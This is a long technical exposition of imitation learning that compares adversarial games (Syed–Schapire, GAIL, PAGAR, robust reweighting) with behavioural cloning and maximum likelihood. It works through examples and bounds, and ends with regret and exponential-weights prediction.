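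If policy B is also available, with (0.5, 0.9), the learner can do better by mixing the two policies. B alone guarantees no lead, because it leads by 0.4 on the second feature but only ties on the first. Following A in four runs out of five and B in the fifth gives an average lead of 0.16 on both features. The judge can prevent any larger lead by putting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the two features, so 0.16 is the value of the game.

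The game value is never negative. By the minimax theorem, it would be the same if the judge announced the weights first. The learner could then play the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator.

A real problem has far too many deterministic policies to list, so Syed and Schapire use a *multiplicative-weights* method that never lists them. It runs for $N$ rounds and starts with equal weights on all features. In each round:

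1. The program plans the best policy for the current weights, which is an ordinary planning problem.
2. It computes that policy's lead over the demonstrator on each feature, $g_i$, as an average per step.
3. It multiplies the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{(g_i+2)/4}$, where $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/N})$, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Because $\beta$ is below 1, weight moves away from features on which the learner is ahead and towards those on which it is behind. At the end, the learner mixes all $N$ policies equally.

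In the example with $N=1{,}000$, the learner plays B for the first 111 rounds, while the first feature's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. After that it plays A about four times as often as B. The final mixture is 71 per cent A and guarantees a lead of 0.142, a little below the game value.

The method works because the policy in each round is a best response to that round's weights, so it earns at least $v^*$ against them. The judge's changing weights do almost as well as the best fixed weights in hindsight, with a gap that shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln k/N}$. The average policy therefore cannot fall far below $v^*$ against any fixed weights.

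For a fixed accuracy, the number of rounds $N$ has to grow only with $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features. If the other sources of error are negligible, Syed and Schapire's theorem shows that about 9,300 rounds with 10 features, or 28,000 with 1,000 features, are enough to come within 0.1 per step of the demonstrator's reward plus $v^*$. The guarantee holds with high probability, given enough demonstrations to estimate her feature averages. It degrades gradually if the features do not quite capture the true reward.

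This all depends on knowing the signs of the weights. If more of the first feature might be bad, the true weights could be $(-1, 0)$, and policy A would do worse than the demonstrator by 0.2. A designer who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. The judge can then punish a difference from the demonstrator in either direction. Even one uncertain feature makes the game value fall to zero, because the judge can put all the weight on it. A policy that matches the demonstrator on that feature and beats her on the others would still be an improvement, but the game value no longer distinguishes it from an exact copy.

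Syed and Schapire compared their game with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching in a driving simulator. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Feature matching reproduced this behavior, while the game produced a driver at medium speed with no collisions or departures. They also ran the game without a demonstrator, by setting $\mu_E$ to zero, and got the same speed, again with no collisions or departures, so the improvement over the bad driver seems to have come entirely from what the designer knew about the features.

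The other demonstrator drove fast and did not care about collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. With the game, the learner matched her speed and had 0.5 collisions per second, about half her rate but more than it had with no demonstrator. If it had slowed down, the judge could have put all the weight on speed, and the learner would have scored worse than she did.

### A neural network as judge

Both methods rely on a short list of good features, which is hard to write for a complicated body. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trained neural-network policies against the adversaries from both methods on a simulated robot called Ant, and the policies did worse than one that acts at random. A learner can match or beat the demonstrator on every listed feature without behaving like her, and the features may leave out what makes her successful.

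Their own method, usually called GAIL, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The network looks at a state and an action and gives a probability, $D(s,a)$, that they came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The game is

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\ln D(s,a)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\bigl[\ln(1-D(s,a))\bigr]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is causal entropy and $\lambda$ is a setting that Ho and Ermon left at zero in all but one task. The first two terms are minus the judge's log loss, so the judge tries to tell the players apart and the learner tries to prevent it.

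If the demonstrator turns left at a fork 80 per cent of the time and the learner 50 per cent, the best judge gives a left turn a probability of $D = 0.5/(0.5+0.8) = 0.38$ of being the learner's, and a right turn 0.71. The learner treats $\ln D$ as a cost, which is $-0.96$ for left and $-0.34$ for right, so it starts turning left more often. When it reaches 80 per cent, the best judge gives both turns a probability of 1/2, and the costs are equal.

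Ho and Ermon proved that, against an ideal judge, the learner minimises the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between its state-action frequencies and the demonstrator's, which is zero only when the two are identical. The learner can therefore imitate the demonstrator exactly, which a short list of features may not allow, but it loses the chance that Syed and Schapire's method offers to improve on a poor demonstrator.

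If the record of the demonstrator's behaviour is small, the ideal judge would train the learner poorly. It could memorise the recorded situations and attribute everything else to the learner, which would discourage the learner from going anywhere the demonstrator happened not to go. The method is useful because a neural network tends to treat similar situations alike. The theorem about the ideal judge therefore does not describe the judge that the program trains.

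In practice the program runs the current policy, adjusts the judge and then the policy a little, and repeats. Ho and Ermon tried this on nine simulated control tasks, where the demonstrators were programs trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where acting at random scores zero. On a simulated humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every number of demonstrations they tested. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL's main drawback is the amount of practice it needs, which was about as many steps in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

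Training can also be unstable, because each player learns against an opponent that keeps changing. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) studied one cause, the rule that turns the judge's output into a reward. At the fork, the demonstrator turns left 1.6 times as often as the learner and right 0.4 times as often. GAIL's rule takes the logarithm of one plus this ratio, which gives rewards of 0.96 for left and 0.34 for right. Another common rule takes the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 0.47 and $-0.92$. Both rules reward left turns more, but GAIL's reward is always positive, so if a run ends when the learner reaches its goal, the learner can collect more reward by delaying its arrival.

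Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better rule. The model started from four known rules written as code and combined them in pairs. A program then trained a policy with each new rule and kept the rules whose policies came closest to the demonstrations. They ran the search on a small version of the game Space Invaders. The rule it found beat the four human-designed ones on other games and on simulated robots, each time with 10 demonstrations. The new rule does not come from any known measure of distance between behaviours, so the theory does not guarantee that training with it will converge.

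### What the judge may compare

A judge can penalize only the differences it can observe. Swamy and colleagues used this to classify imitation methods and work out how far the learner's total reward can fall below the demonstrator's. Their bounds apply to any method that solves its game to within an error $\varepsilon$. This error is roughly the largest average difference per step, suitably scaled, that the judge can still find.

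A judge can compare the rewards from complete runs by both players, or it can compare *action values*. The value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and then following a given policy to the end of the run. On the demonstrator's runs, the judge measures how much the learner would lose by replacing her action with its own. On the learner's runs, it measures how much better her action would have been than the learner's.

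| The judge compares | The learner needs | Shortfall grows at most like | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, on both players' runs | Practice in the environment | $\varepsilon T$ | GAIL, Abbeel and Ng's method |
| Action values, on the demonstrator's runs | Only the record | $\varepsilon T^2$ | Behavioural cloning |
| Action values, on the learner's runs | Practice, and a demonstrator who answers questions | $\varepsilon HT$ | DAgger |

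The toy problem Cliff shows where the extra factor of $T$ comes from. Take runs of 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.001$. Suppose the learner slips at the first step with probability 0.001 and then stays at the bottom for the rest of the run. A judge that uses the learner's runs measures an average difference of about 0.001 at every step, and the total shortfall is 0.1. A judge that uses only the demonstrator's runs has no data from the bottom, so the learner could slip at the first step with probability 0.1 and the average difference over 100 steps would still be 0.001. When this learner acts for itself, it falls in one run out of ten and loses about 100 each time, so the shortfall is 10.

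Swamy and colleagues proved that the first two bounds have the right order by showing that some problems produce losses of that size.

The $H$ in the last row measures *recoverability*, or how much one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If she can correct any mistake in a step or two, $H$ is small and the shortfall grows like $\varepsilon T$. On Cliff she can't, so $H$ is about $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

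Practice doesn't remove this difficulty either. A learner that errs with the same small probability at every step of Cliff loses an amount proportional to $T^2$, however it was trained. To keep the difference the judge measures at $\varepsilon$, the learner must err less often as the runs get longer.

Comparing rewards also makes the learner's search harder. If each of four actions leads to a different state, there are $4^{16}$ possible runs of 16 steps, or about 4.3 billion, and the learner may have to search among them for the one that matches. If it compares action values instead, it only has to choose among four actions in each of 16 situations, or 64 options in total.

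The measurements available to the judge matter as much as the runs it is given. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through trees, with a demonstrator who sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger, trained to match her average action, flew into the first tree, even though she was available to correct it. A learner trained against a judge that checked only whether the drone swerved, not in which direction, got through the trees.

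### Rewards under which the demonstrator does well

In Syed and Schapire's game, the adversary can choose weights that don't explain the demonstrator's behavior. If she drives slowly and never crashes, it can still put all the weight on speed. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) restrict the adversary to rewards under which she does well, though not necessarily as well as possible. They call their method PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward).

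Let $U_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. In the simplest version, the judge may choose any reward for which the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy is at most some number $c$:

$$R_c=\Bigl\{r:\;\max_{\pi'}U_r(\pi')-U_r(\pi_E)\le c\Bigr\}.$$

The learner then tries to keep its own shortfall small under all of these rewards:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{r\in R_c}\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}U_r(\pi')-U_r(\pi)\Bigr].$$

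A set of rewards can be better than a single one. Suppose the demonstrator goes to one of two places in each run, each half the time. The reward is $\omega$ at the first place and $1-\omega$ at the second. Her shortfall is zero when $\omega=0.5$, so that reward explains her best. But every policy is optimal for that reward, so a program that plans for it might always go to the first place. If $c=0.1$, the judge can choose any $\omega$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A learner that always goes to the first place then has a shortfall of 0.2 when $\omega=0.4$. A learner that goes to each place half the time has a shortfall of at most 0.1, and every other policy has a larger shortfall for some $\omega$ in that range.

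*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives a fuller example. The task is to visit each of two places with probability at least one half. The reward that best fit the demonstrations counted visits to only one place, and its optimal policy reached the other less than a quarter of the time. With a large enough set of rewards, the game produced a policy that did the task.

Their basic guarantee assumes that some policies are acceptable for the task and the rest are not. Suppose ten policies are acceptable. A reward fits the task if it ranks all ten above every other policy. If the judge's set contains such a reward, and the learner's policy ranks in the top ten under every reward in the set, the policy must be acceptable, because an unacceptable policy would rank below all ten under the reward that fits. The learner doesn't need to know which reward that is.

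Choosing the size of the set is difficult. A set that is too small may not contain any reward that fits the task, while one that is too large may contain both a reward and its negative, and no policy can do well under both. For large problems, the theorems also require some policy to have a small shortfall under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li think it is reasonable to expect this of the demonstrator's policy. Since nobody knows the true task reward, they suggest adjusting the size of the set according to how the learner performs, which requires some way of telling whether the learner succeeded.

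In practice PAGAR trains three neural networks: the reward, the learner's policy, and a second policy trained to score as high as possible under the current reward. Zhou and Li tested it in small mazes where the learner sees only the area in front of it. With 10 demonstrations, or even one, it reached high scores after less practice than the methods it was built on, including GAIL. They then took demonstrations from one type of maze and had the learners practise in harder layouts that had no demonstrations. PAGAR again did better than GAIL and two other methods.

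PAGAR can also help when the learner can't practise and has to rely on recorded data. Adding it to an existing method called RECOIL raised the average score of a simulated running robot from 81 to 93 and that of another robot, Ant, from 113 to 121. It made no difference on a third robot. These are averages over four training runs, and the running robot's original score varied a lot between runs, so part of PAGAR's benefit there may be steadier training.

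### Changing the environment

The adversary can also change how the environment responds to actions. Syed and Schapire sketch a cautious version for a learner that does not know the transition probabilities. The learner estimates them for the states and actions the demonstrator visited often, and assumes that all others lead to a dead state. This keeps the learner from relying on parts of the environment it knows nothing about, but the environment itself stays the same.

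Agrawal and colleagues consider a robot that has to work after its joints stiffen or its motors weaken. It has demonstrations from the original robot only, and no chance to practise. The adversary may change the probabilities of the next state, for every state and action, by up to $\rho$ in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The learner solves

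$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{P'}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d(P')}\bigl[\mathrm{loss}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $P'$ is the changed environment and $d(P')$ describes how often the demonstrator's policy would visit each state in it.

The learner has no data from $P'$, so Agrawal and colleagues replace the changed environment with changed visit frequencies. They prove that these frequencies can move by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ in total variation, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. With $\gamma=0.99$, a change of 0.001 in each transition shifts the frequencies by at most 0.1. A change of 0.01 raises the bound to 1, which total variation can never exceed anyway. For long tasks, the bound is therefore useful only if the environment changes very little.

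Their adversary then gives each recorded transition a new weight. An earlier method, distributionally robust behavioural cloning, lets the adversary use weights that no real environment could produce. Agrawal and colleagues add the usual balance condition on visit counts, that a player can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. They weight whole transitions (state, action and next state) so that they can write this condition without knowing $P'$. The adversary gives more weight to transitions where the learner imitates badly, or that lead to states where it later does.

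Reweighting the record protects the learner against changes that make rare but recorded situations more common. If the record contains a few moments when the robot was off balance, the learner will study those more carefully. Reweighting can't protect against situations missing from the record. The game also keeps the demonstrator's policy fixed when the environment changes, although a good driver would probably drive differently on ice. It measures loss along the demonstrator's path, so it doesn't count the errors that build up once the learner leaves that path.

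The results are better than these limits might suggest. Agrawal and colleagues changed gravity, joint stiffness, damping, friction or motor range on four simulated robots and ran each policy 100 times. Ordinary cloning quickly got worse. The earlier robust method did better, and the new one did best on three of the robots, including Ant, where its score hardly fell. On the fourth, it did worse than the earlier method when damping or friction increased. The researchers had tuned the earlier method separately for each robot but the new one only on Ant, and they report that minor adjustments closed most of this gap. This suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the robot, and a user without a simulator of the changed robot would have to guess it.

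Training a robust policy from scratch for every task is slow. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, by three of the same researchers, applies the game to a *behaviour foundation model*. Such a model learns a large family of policies in advance from exploratory data, and a short list of numbers selects one of them. Fitting those numbers to a few demonstrations takes seconds or minutes. The robust version keeps the model fixed and uses the game only to choose these numbers.

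Its faster variant lets the adversary move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the recorded states where the learner does best to the one where it does worst. If the learner's loss is 1 in a tenth of the recorded states and 0 in the rest, an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.05$ can raise the average loss from 0.1 to at most 0.15. The slower variant adds the balance condition, which makes the adversary more realistic. On three simulated bodies, both variants did much better than the ordinary model when the dynamics changed and stayed competitive when nothing changed. They were also orders of magnitude faster than the methods that train a new policy for each task.

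When $\varepsilon$ is small, the learner in the faster variant minimises its average loss plus a penalty for its single worst recorded situation. This is sensible if that situation is a rare emergency, but if it is a recording error, the learner gives the most weight to imitating something the demonstrator never did.

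## How the results differ from statistical prediction

The usual statistical way to predict a demonstrator is maximum likelihood, as in behavioural cloning with log loss. A game against an adversary often gives nearly the same prediction, and when the two differ, the game's prediction is not always better.

### Good luck in the record

Theorists often describe the weights that solve the maximum causal entropy game as the maximum-likelihood weights. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows when the two are the same.

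Every reward function $r$ has a policy $\pi_r$, which the softened-maximum recursion computes. The game and maximum likelihood both choose one reward, but they use different losses. The game's loss is $V_r$, the best score that any policy can expect under $r$ (including the bonus for randomness), minus the reward that the demonstrator collected in the record. Maximum likelihood uses the log loss of $\pi_r$ on her actions. With the bonus at its standard size, every run satisfies

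$$V_r-\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{t}\delta_t=-\sum_{t}\ln\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\delta_t$ measures luck as the value of the state that came next minus the average value of the states that could have come next. It averages zero over random transitions, so the two losses are equal with unlimited data. If only the demonstrator's choices are random, $\delta_t$ is always zero and the losses are equal on any finite record too.

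Suppose a driver chooses between a back road and a motorway that is clear half the time, and the only feature is whether she gets a clear motorway. On 20 recorded trips she takes the motorway ten times and finds it clear on eight of them. Maximum likelihood uses only her choices, so it predicts the motorway half the time. The game's solution is a policy that gives a clear motorway on 8 trips in 20. Since the motorway is clear only half the time, that policy has to take it on 80 per cent of trips, so her good luck shows up as a stronger preference for the motorway.

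Maximum likelihood is better here. If she takes the motorway half the time, the game needs about three times as many trips to estimate that frequency equally well, because the number of clear trips depends on the traffic as well as on her.

The designer could avoid the problem by making "took the motorway" the feature. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that a policy gives it, the game and maximum likelihood give the same result on every record, even with random transitions. Behavioural cloning with log loss is therefore also a game of this kind, so formulating a method as a game does not by itself make it more cautious.

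### Convexity and the rate of learning

The game has a computational advantage when transitions are random. Its loss is always convex because it is the largest of many linear functions of the reward, one for each policy. The luck term can make the log loss non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step problem with one recorded run, where the log loss is 1.29 under one reward and 1.48 under another, but 1.64 under the reward halfway between them. A program that moves downhill could get stuck on the wrong side of such a hump. The game's losses for the same three rewards are 0.35, 0.43 and 0.28, so the halfway reward has the lowest loss.

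When transitions are random, maximum likelihood may make better use of the data but be too hard to compute. Nobody knows whether any method of inferring rewards can be both as accurate as possible and efficient to compute.

In earlier analyses of the game, the guaranteed error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved this to $1/n$ for rewards that are weighted sums of features, so reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. The error here is the extra log loss on a new run compared with the best policy in the family. The result doesn't require the demonstrator's own policy to be in the family, but it does require that different weights produce different behaviour and that $n$ is large enough. The guaranteed error in the learner's total reward still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general. The paper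 contains no experiments.

### A loss other than log loss

With other losses, the two approaches can give different answers even when only the demonstrator is random. In the earlier example, the demonstrator chooses among three positions with a mean of 1.2, and the learner knows only the mean. A statistician might fit the exponential model, which makes position 2 the most probable at 0.438, and guess position 2 every time. If the model is right, the expected zero-one loss is 0.562. But a demonstrator with this mean could choose position 2 anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent of the time, so the true expected loss could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

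The game's answer, which mixes positions 1 and 2, loses exactly 0.6 against every demonstrator with this mean. It loses 0.038 more than the statistician's guess if the fitted model is right, and 0.2 less in the worst case. If the record also includes how often the demonstrator chose each position, both methods guess the most common one.

### The case for plain cloning

Most of the games in this area require known transition probabilities or a chance to practise. Cloning requires neither, and Foster and colleagues showed that it can need surprisingly few demonstrations. For a deterministic demonstrator, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning with log loss falls short of her expected total reward by at most

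$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward over a run and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The horizon doesn't appear. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, the shortfall is at most 14 per cent of $R$, whether a run has ten decisions or ten thousand.

The proof is based on whole runs instead of single decisions. The learner's run is the same as the demonstrator's until the learner first departs from what she would do, so the chance of a departure is the same whether the learner acts for itself or we compare its choices with hers along her own runs. The learner loses at most $R$ in a run with a departure, however many errors follow. On Cliff, for example, a learner that falls in one run out of a hundred loses at most a hundredth of $R$ on average. Swamy and colleagues' quadratic bound for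 cloning is still correct, but it assumes a given error per step, while this proof bounds the chance of any error in a run.

The bound holds only if the family contains the demonstrator's policy and doesn't grow with the horizon. A learner that fits a separate policy for each step violates the second condition, because $\ln|\Pi|$ is then proportional to $T$. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, $R$ is also as large as $T$, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this order for every family of policies, even if it can query the demonstrator.

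If the demonstrator randomises, the error generally shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The error is larger when her random choices affect the reward more. If a driver passes a tree on the left or right at random and both sides are equally good, her randomness does not make the error shrink more slowly. If her choices do matter and each of the $T$ steps can earn up to 1, the number of demonstrations may have to grow like $T^2$.

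Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. With rewards scaled to the same range for every horizon, longer runs did not noticeably increase the shortfall. The shortfall did increase in a task where the learner had to close brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy. In every test the learner's network had the same architecture as the demonstrator's, so the learner's family of policies was certain to contain hers, which is not guaranteed when a robot learns from a person.

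### When actions are continuous

The proof for cloning also relies on the learner being able to take exactly the same action as the demonstrator. The learner can do this when choosing among three lanes, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off, so almost every run contains a departure and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow much faster than quadratically with the horizon. This can happen even in systems where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the demonstrator in control. In some problems of this kind, any smooth, deterministic learner makes errors when it is in control that are exponentially larger, as a function of the horizon, than its errors on the demonstrator's runs. For example, an error that grows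 by 10 per cent a step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and about 190 million times as large after 200.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. The learner can't tell the systems apart using the recorded demonstrations. Each demonstrator keeps her own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation. A learner that copies the recorded actions closely will destabilise at least one of the systems. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning drifted so far that random actions eventually did better.

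The theorem has important exceptions. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid exponential growth in error, and so can *diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and can randomise differently in each state. Both did better than ordinary cloning in the simulation. Simple cloning also works if the demonstrator's runs are spread widely enough and she keeps the system stable. But if the system itself may be unstable, exponential growth in error is unavoidable for every method that has only the record, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice.

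Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that a learner that knows the transition probabilities can avoid this growth if the true reward is among those the adversary may choose. The demonstrator's policy misses the recorded averages only by the sampling error, and the learner picks a policy that misses them by no more. The two policies can therefore differ by at most twice the sampling error. With 100 demonstrations and a reward that is a single feature between 0 and 1 per run, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling error of 0.136, so the learner falls short by at most 0.27 at 95 per cent confidence. (A bonus for randomness would add a little to this.)

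This protection comes from knowing how the system responds. Simchowitz and colleagues note that procedures without an adversary could also use this knowledge to avoid the problem, although they may be slow to compute.

### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

A learner often cannot reproduce the demonstrator's policy. An autonomous car, for example, may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at a junction. Statisticians call a family of models *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the true one.

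Minimising log loss can then produce a poor policy even with unlimited data. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and a driver stays in the left lane for the whole run in 99 per cent of her runs and in the right lane for the whole run in the other 1 per cent. The learner has to use the same probability of "left" at every step, whatever happened earlier. Always choosing left would match 99 per cent of her runs. But minimising log loss matches the overall frequency, so the learner chooses left with probability 0.99 at each step. Only 37 per cent of its runs then stay in the left lane throughout, and nearly all the others switch lanes, which she never does.

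Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, both for imitation in general and for language models, which developers train by cloning text one token at a time. They measured error as a distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's probabilities for whole runs. A learner trained with log loss can have a larger error than the best available policy, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon. In some cases it learns nothing useful, because a good policy gives zero probability to something the demonstrator occasionally does.

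A min-max method removes the growth. It compares each policy with the rival that makes it look worst, and it limits how much any one run can count, so the driver's rare runs can't outweigh the rest. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the method's error is at most a constant factor times the best policy's error, plus a sampling error, but the method is impractical to compute. They also improved the ordinary log loss so that the factor is roughly $T$ at worst, and proved that no method that sums a separate loss for each step can do better in general.

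They also proved that, for a simple class of sequence models, no efficient program can achieve a constant factor, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. When there are only two possible actions, a program can reduce the factor to about $T/K$ for any fixed $K$, but a larger $K$ takes more computing time.

The learner may also need to know which of its unavoidable mistakes matter. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that it can learn this only by interacting with the environment. They use a game in which the adversary chooses the reward. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of policies, their method STILE compares the policies' visit frequencies with the demonstrator's record, using whichever test best separates them. STILE's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length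 of the run, but nobody has an efficient version for large families of policies without further assumptions.

Learners are often started from states in the demonstrator's record to reduce the practice they need. This can backfire if the learner can't reach those states by itself. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from halfway through but never manage the first half. In tests on simulated robots, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues got better results by adding starting states from other data, such as weaker demonstrations, that covered what the learner could do.

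*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested learners whose networks were smaller than the demonstrator's. In its method, the adversary chooses action values, and the learner needs a model that can represent the demonstrator's action values but not necessarily her policy. With ten rounds of queries to the demonstrator, the method earned more reward than cloning, DAgger and another value-based method, especially when the learner's network was much smaller. Viano, Moulin and colleagues also proved that, without stronger assumptions, no method can get the same benefit from a fixed record instead of queries.

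### Learning from a single demonstration

After a single demonstration, generative adversarial imitation has nearly matched the demonstrator on simulated walking tasks of 1,000 steps, which cloning could not do. The older bounds do not explain this result, because with so little data they allow the learner to lose all the reward.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation of why adversarial imitation can do better than cloning in tasks where a wrong action leads to a bad state with no way out, such as a walking robot falling. The adversarial learner tries to match how often the demonstrator is in each state and takes each action, at every step. If it reaches a state at step 10 that doesn't appear in the record for that step, cloning has no data on what to do there. The adversarial learner can use the rest of the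 record to work out that one action leads to a fall, after which it could not match any of the demonstrator's later states, while another action leads back to them.

Only the last decision has no later steps to guide it. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the expected shortfall over the whole run is at most about 1, however long the run. With $S$ states and $n$ demonstrations, the shortfall also shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{S/n}$, up to a constant factor. Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect in small problems without neural networks, so the networks' ability to generalise can't fully explain it.

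The result depends on the structure of the task. Suppose the demonstrator starts each run in one of many rooms and never leaves it, and one action in each room earns a reward. If the record contains no runs from a room, later steps don't reveal which action to take there, and an error can repeat at all $T$ steps. Xu and colleagues proved that the shortfall can grow in proportion to $T$ for such tasks. The analysis also assumes a deterministic demonstrator and a finite number of states.

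With more data, cloning can have the advantage. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), halving the error bound for a deterministic demonstrator in a random environment takes about twice as many demonstrations with cloning, but four times as many with adversarial imitation. In a deterministic environment, adversarial imitation also needs only about twice as many. Randomness matters because, in the motorway example, traffic adds noise to the averages that the game matches, but not to the driver's choices. Adversarial imitation may still need less data when a simple reward produces a complicated policy, because the number of demonstrations it needs depends on how complicated the possible rewards are, while the number for cloning depends on how complicated the policies are.

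### Five points of comparison

The two kinds of game differ from each other as well as from cloning, so the table lists them separately.

| | Cloning with log loss | Game over rewards | Game over demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The family contains her policy | The true reward is in the allowed set, and the learner knows the transitions or can practise | Her policy is in the constraint set, and the learner knows the transitions |
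| What it bounds | Shortfall from her reward | Shortfall from her reward | The learner's total loss |
| Little data | No guidance in unrecorded situations | Sometimes succeeds with one run, but luck can mislead it | Wide constraint set, so the bound may be useless |
| Changed conditions | Keeps the old action probabilities | Can plan again with the learned reward | Needs constraints that still hold |
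| Computing cost | One supervised fit | Repeated planning or practice | A game over whole policies, so far only in small problems |

Planning again with a learned reward can give wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on 73 per cent of trips, and it is clear half the time. A reward of 1 for choosing the motorway explains this, but so does a reward of 2 for finding it clear. If roadworks then leave the motorway clear only one time in ten, a learner with the reward for choosing it still predicts 73 per cent, as a cloned policy would. A learner with the reward for a clear motorway predicts 55 per cent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise all the rewards that produce the same behaviour, and this set depends on the transition probabilities. Demonstrations under one set of conditions therefore don't determine which prediction is right under another.

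Cloning with a log-linear policy is a convex problem that needs no simulator. The game over rewards can also be convex, but each round involves improving a policy as well as the reward. With suitable updates for both players, the solver's error falls like $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The extra computation may be worthwhile if demonstrations are hard to collect and simulations are easy to run, but the game is usually impractical for a robot that can only practise on real hardware.

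## Predicting a demonstrator who reacts to the predictions

The guarantees so far assume that the demonstrator's policy doesn't change in response to the learner. *Individual-sequence prediction* drops this assumption. The demonstrator makes her decisions one at a time, and before each one she may study the learner's program and all its past predictions. She might be following a habit, tossing a coin, or trying to make the learner fail.

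### Why the learner has to randomise

Suppose the demonstrator comes to the same fork every day, and the learner predicts whether she will turn left or right. If the learner's program is deterministic, she can run it herself, see the prediction, and turn the other way. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, point out that for every deterministic predictor there is a sequence like this, which it gets wrong every time. A University of Utah web page has a working example, a program that guesses coin tosses and always starts with heads. A player who starts with tails and keeps track of the program's calculations can win every round.

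The learner can keep the demonstrator from making every prediction wrong by predicting at random, provided that she must choose before the learner draws its prediction. If she knows only that the learner will predict left with probability 0.7, she can turn right, but the learner will still be correct three times in ten. She can still keep the learner's expected loss at one half or more, as in matching pennies, by always choosing the direction the learner is less likely to predict.

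No method can therefore promise a low total loss against every demonstrator. A good method should still do well when she happens to be predictable, so theorists compare the learner with a benchmark. The best predictor in hindsight would be a list of everything she did, but nobody could have known in advance which list to use. Merhav and Feder conclude that the benchmark has to come from a limited class. The learner starts with $N$ candidate predictors, such as "always left", "the same as yesterday", or policies fitted to different records. Its *regret* after $T$ rounds is its own total loss minus that of the best candidate:

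$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

A deterministic learner can have a large regret even with only two candidates, "always left" and "always right". At least one of them is correct in at least half the rounds, so a learner that is wrong in all of 10,000 rounds has a regret of at least 5,000.

### Exponential weights

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) begins with an easy case in which one candidate never makes a mistake. The learner follows the majority of the candidates that have been right every time so far. Each mistake the learner makes eliminates at least half of these candidates, so with ten candidates it makes at most three mistakes.

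When every candidate is sometimes wrong, this rule would soon eliminate them all. The *exponential-weights* algorithm reduces their influence instead. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1, and in each round:

1. The learner picks a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and makes that candidate's prediction.
2. The demonstrator decides, and the learner works out the loss $\ell_{t,i}$ that each candidate would have had.
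3. The learner multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number.

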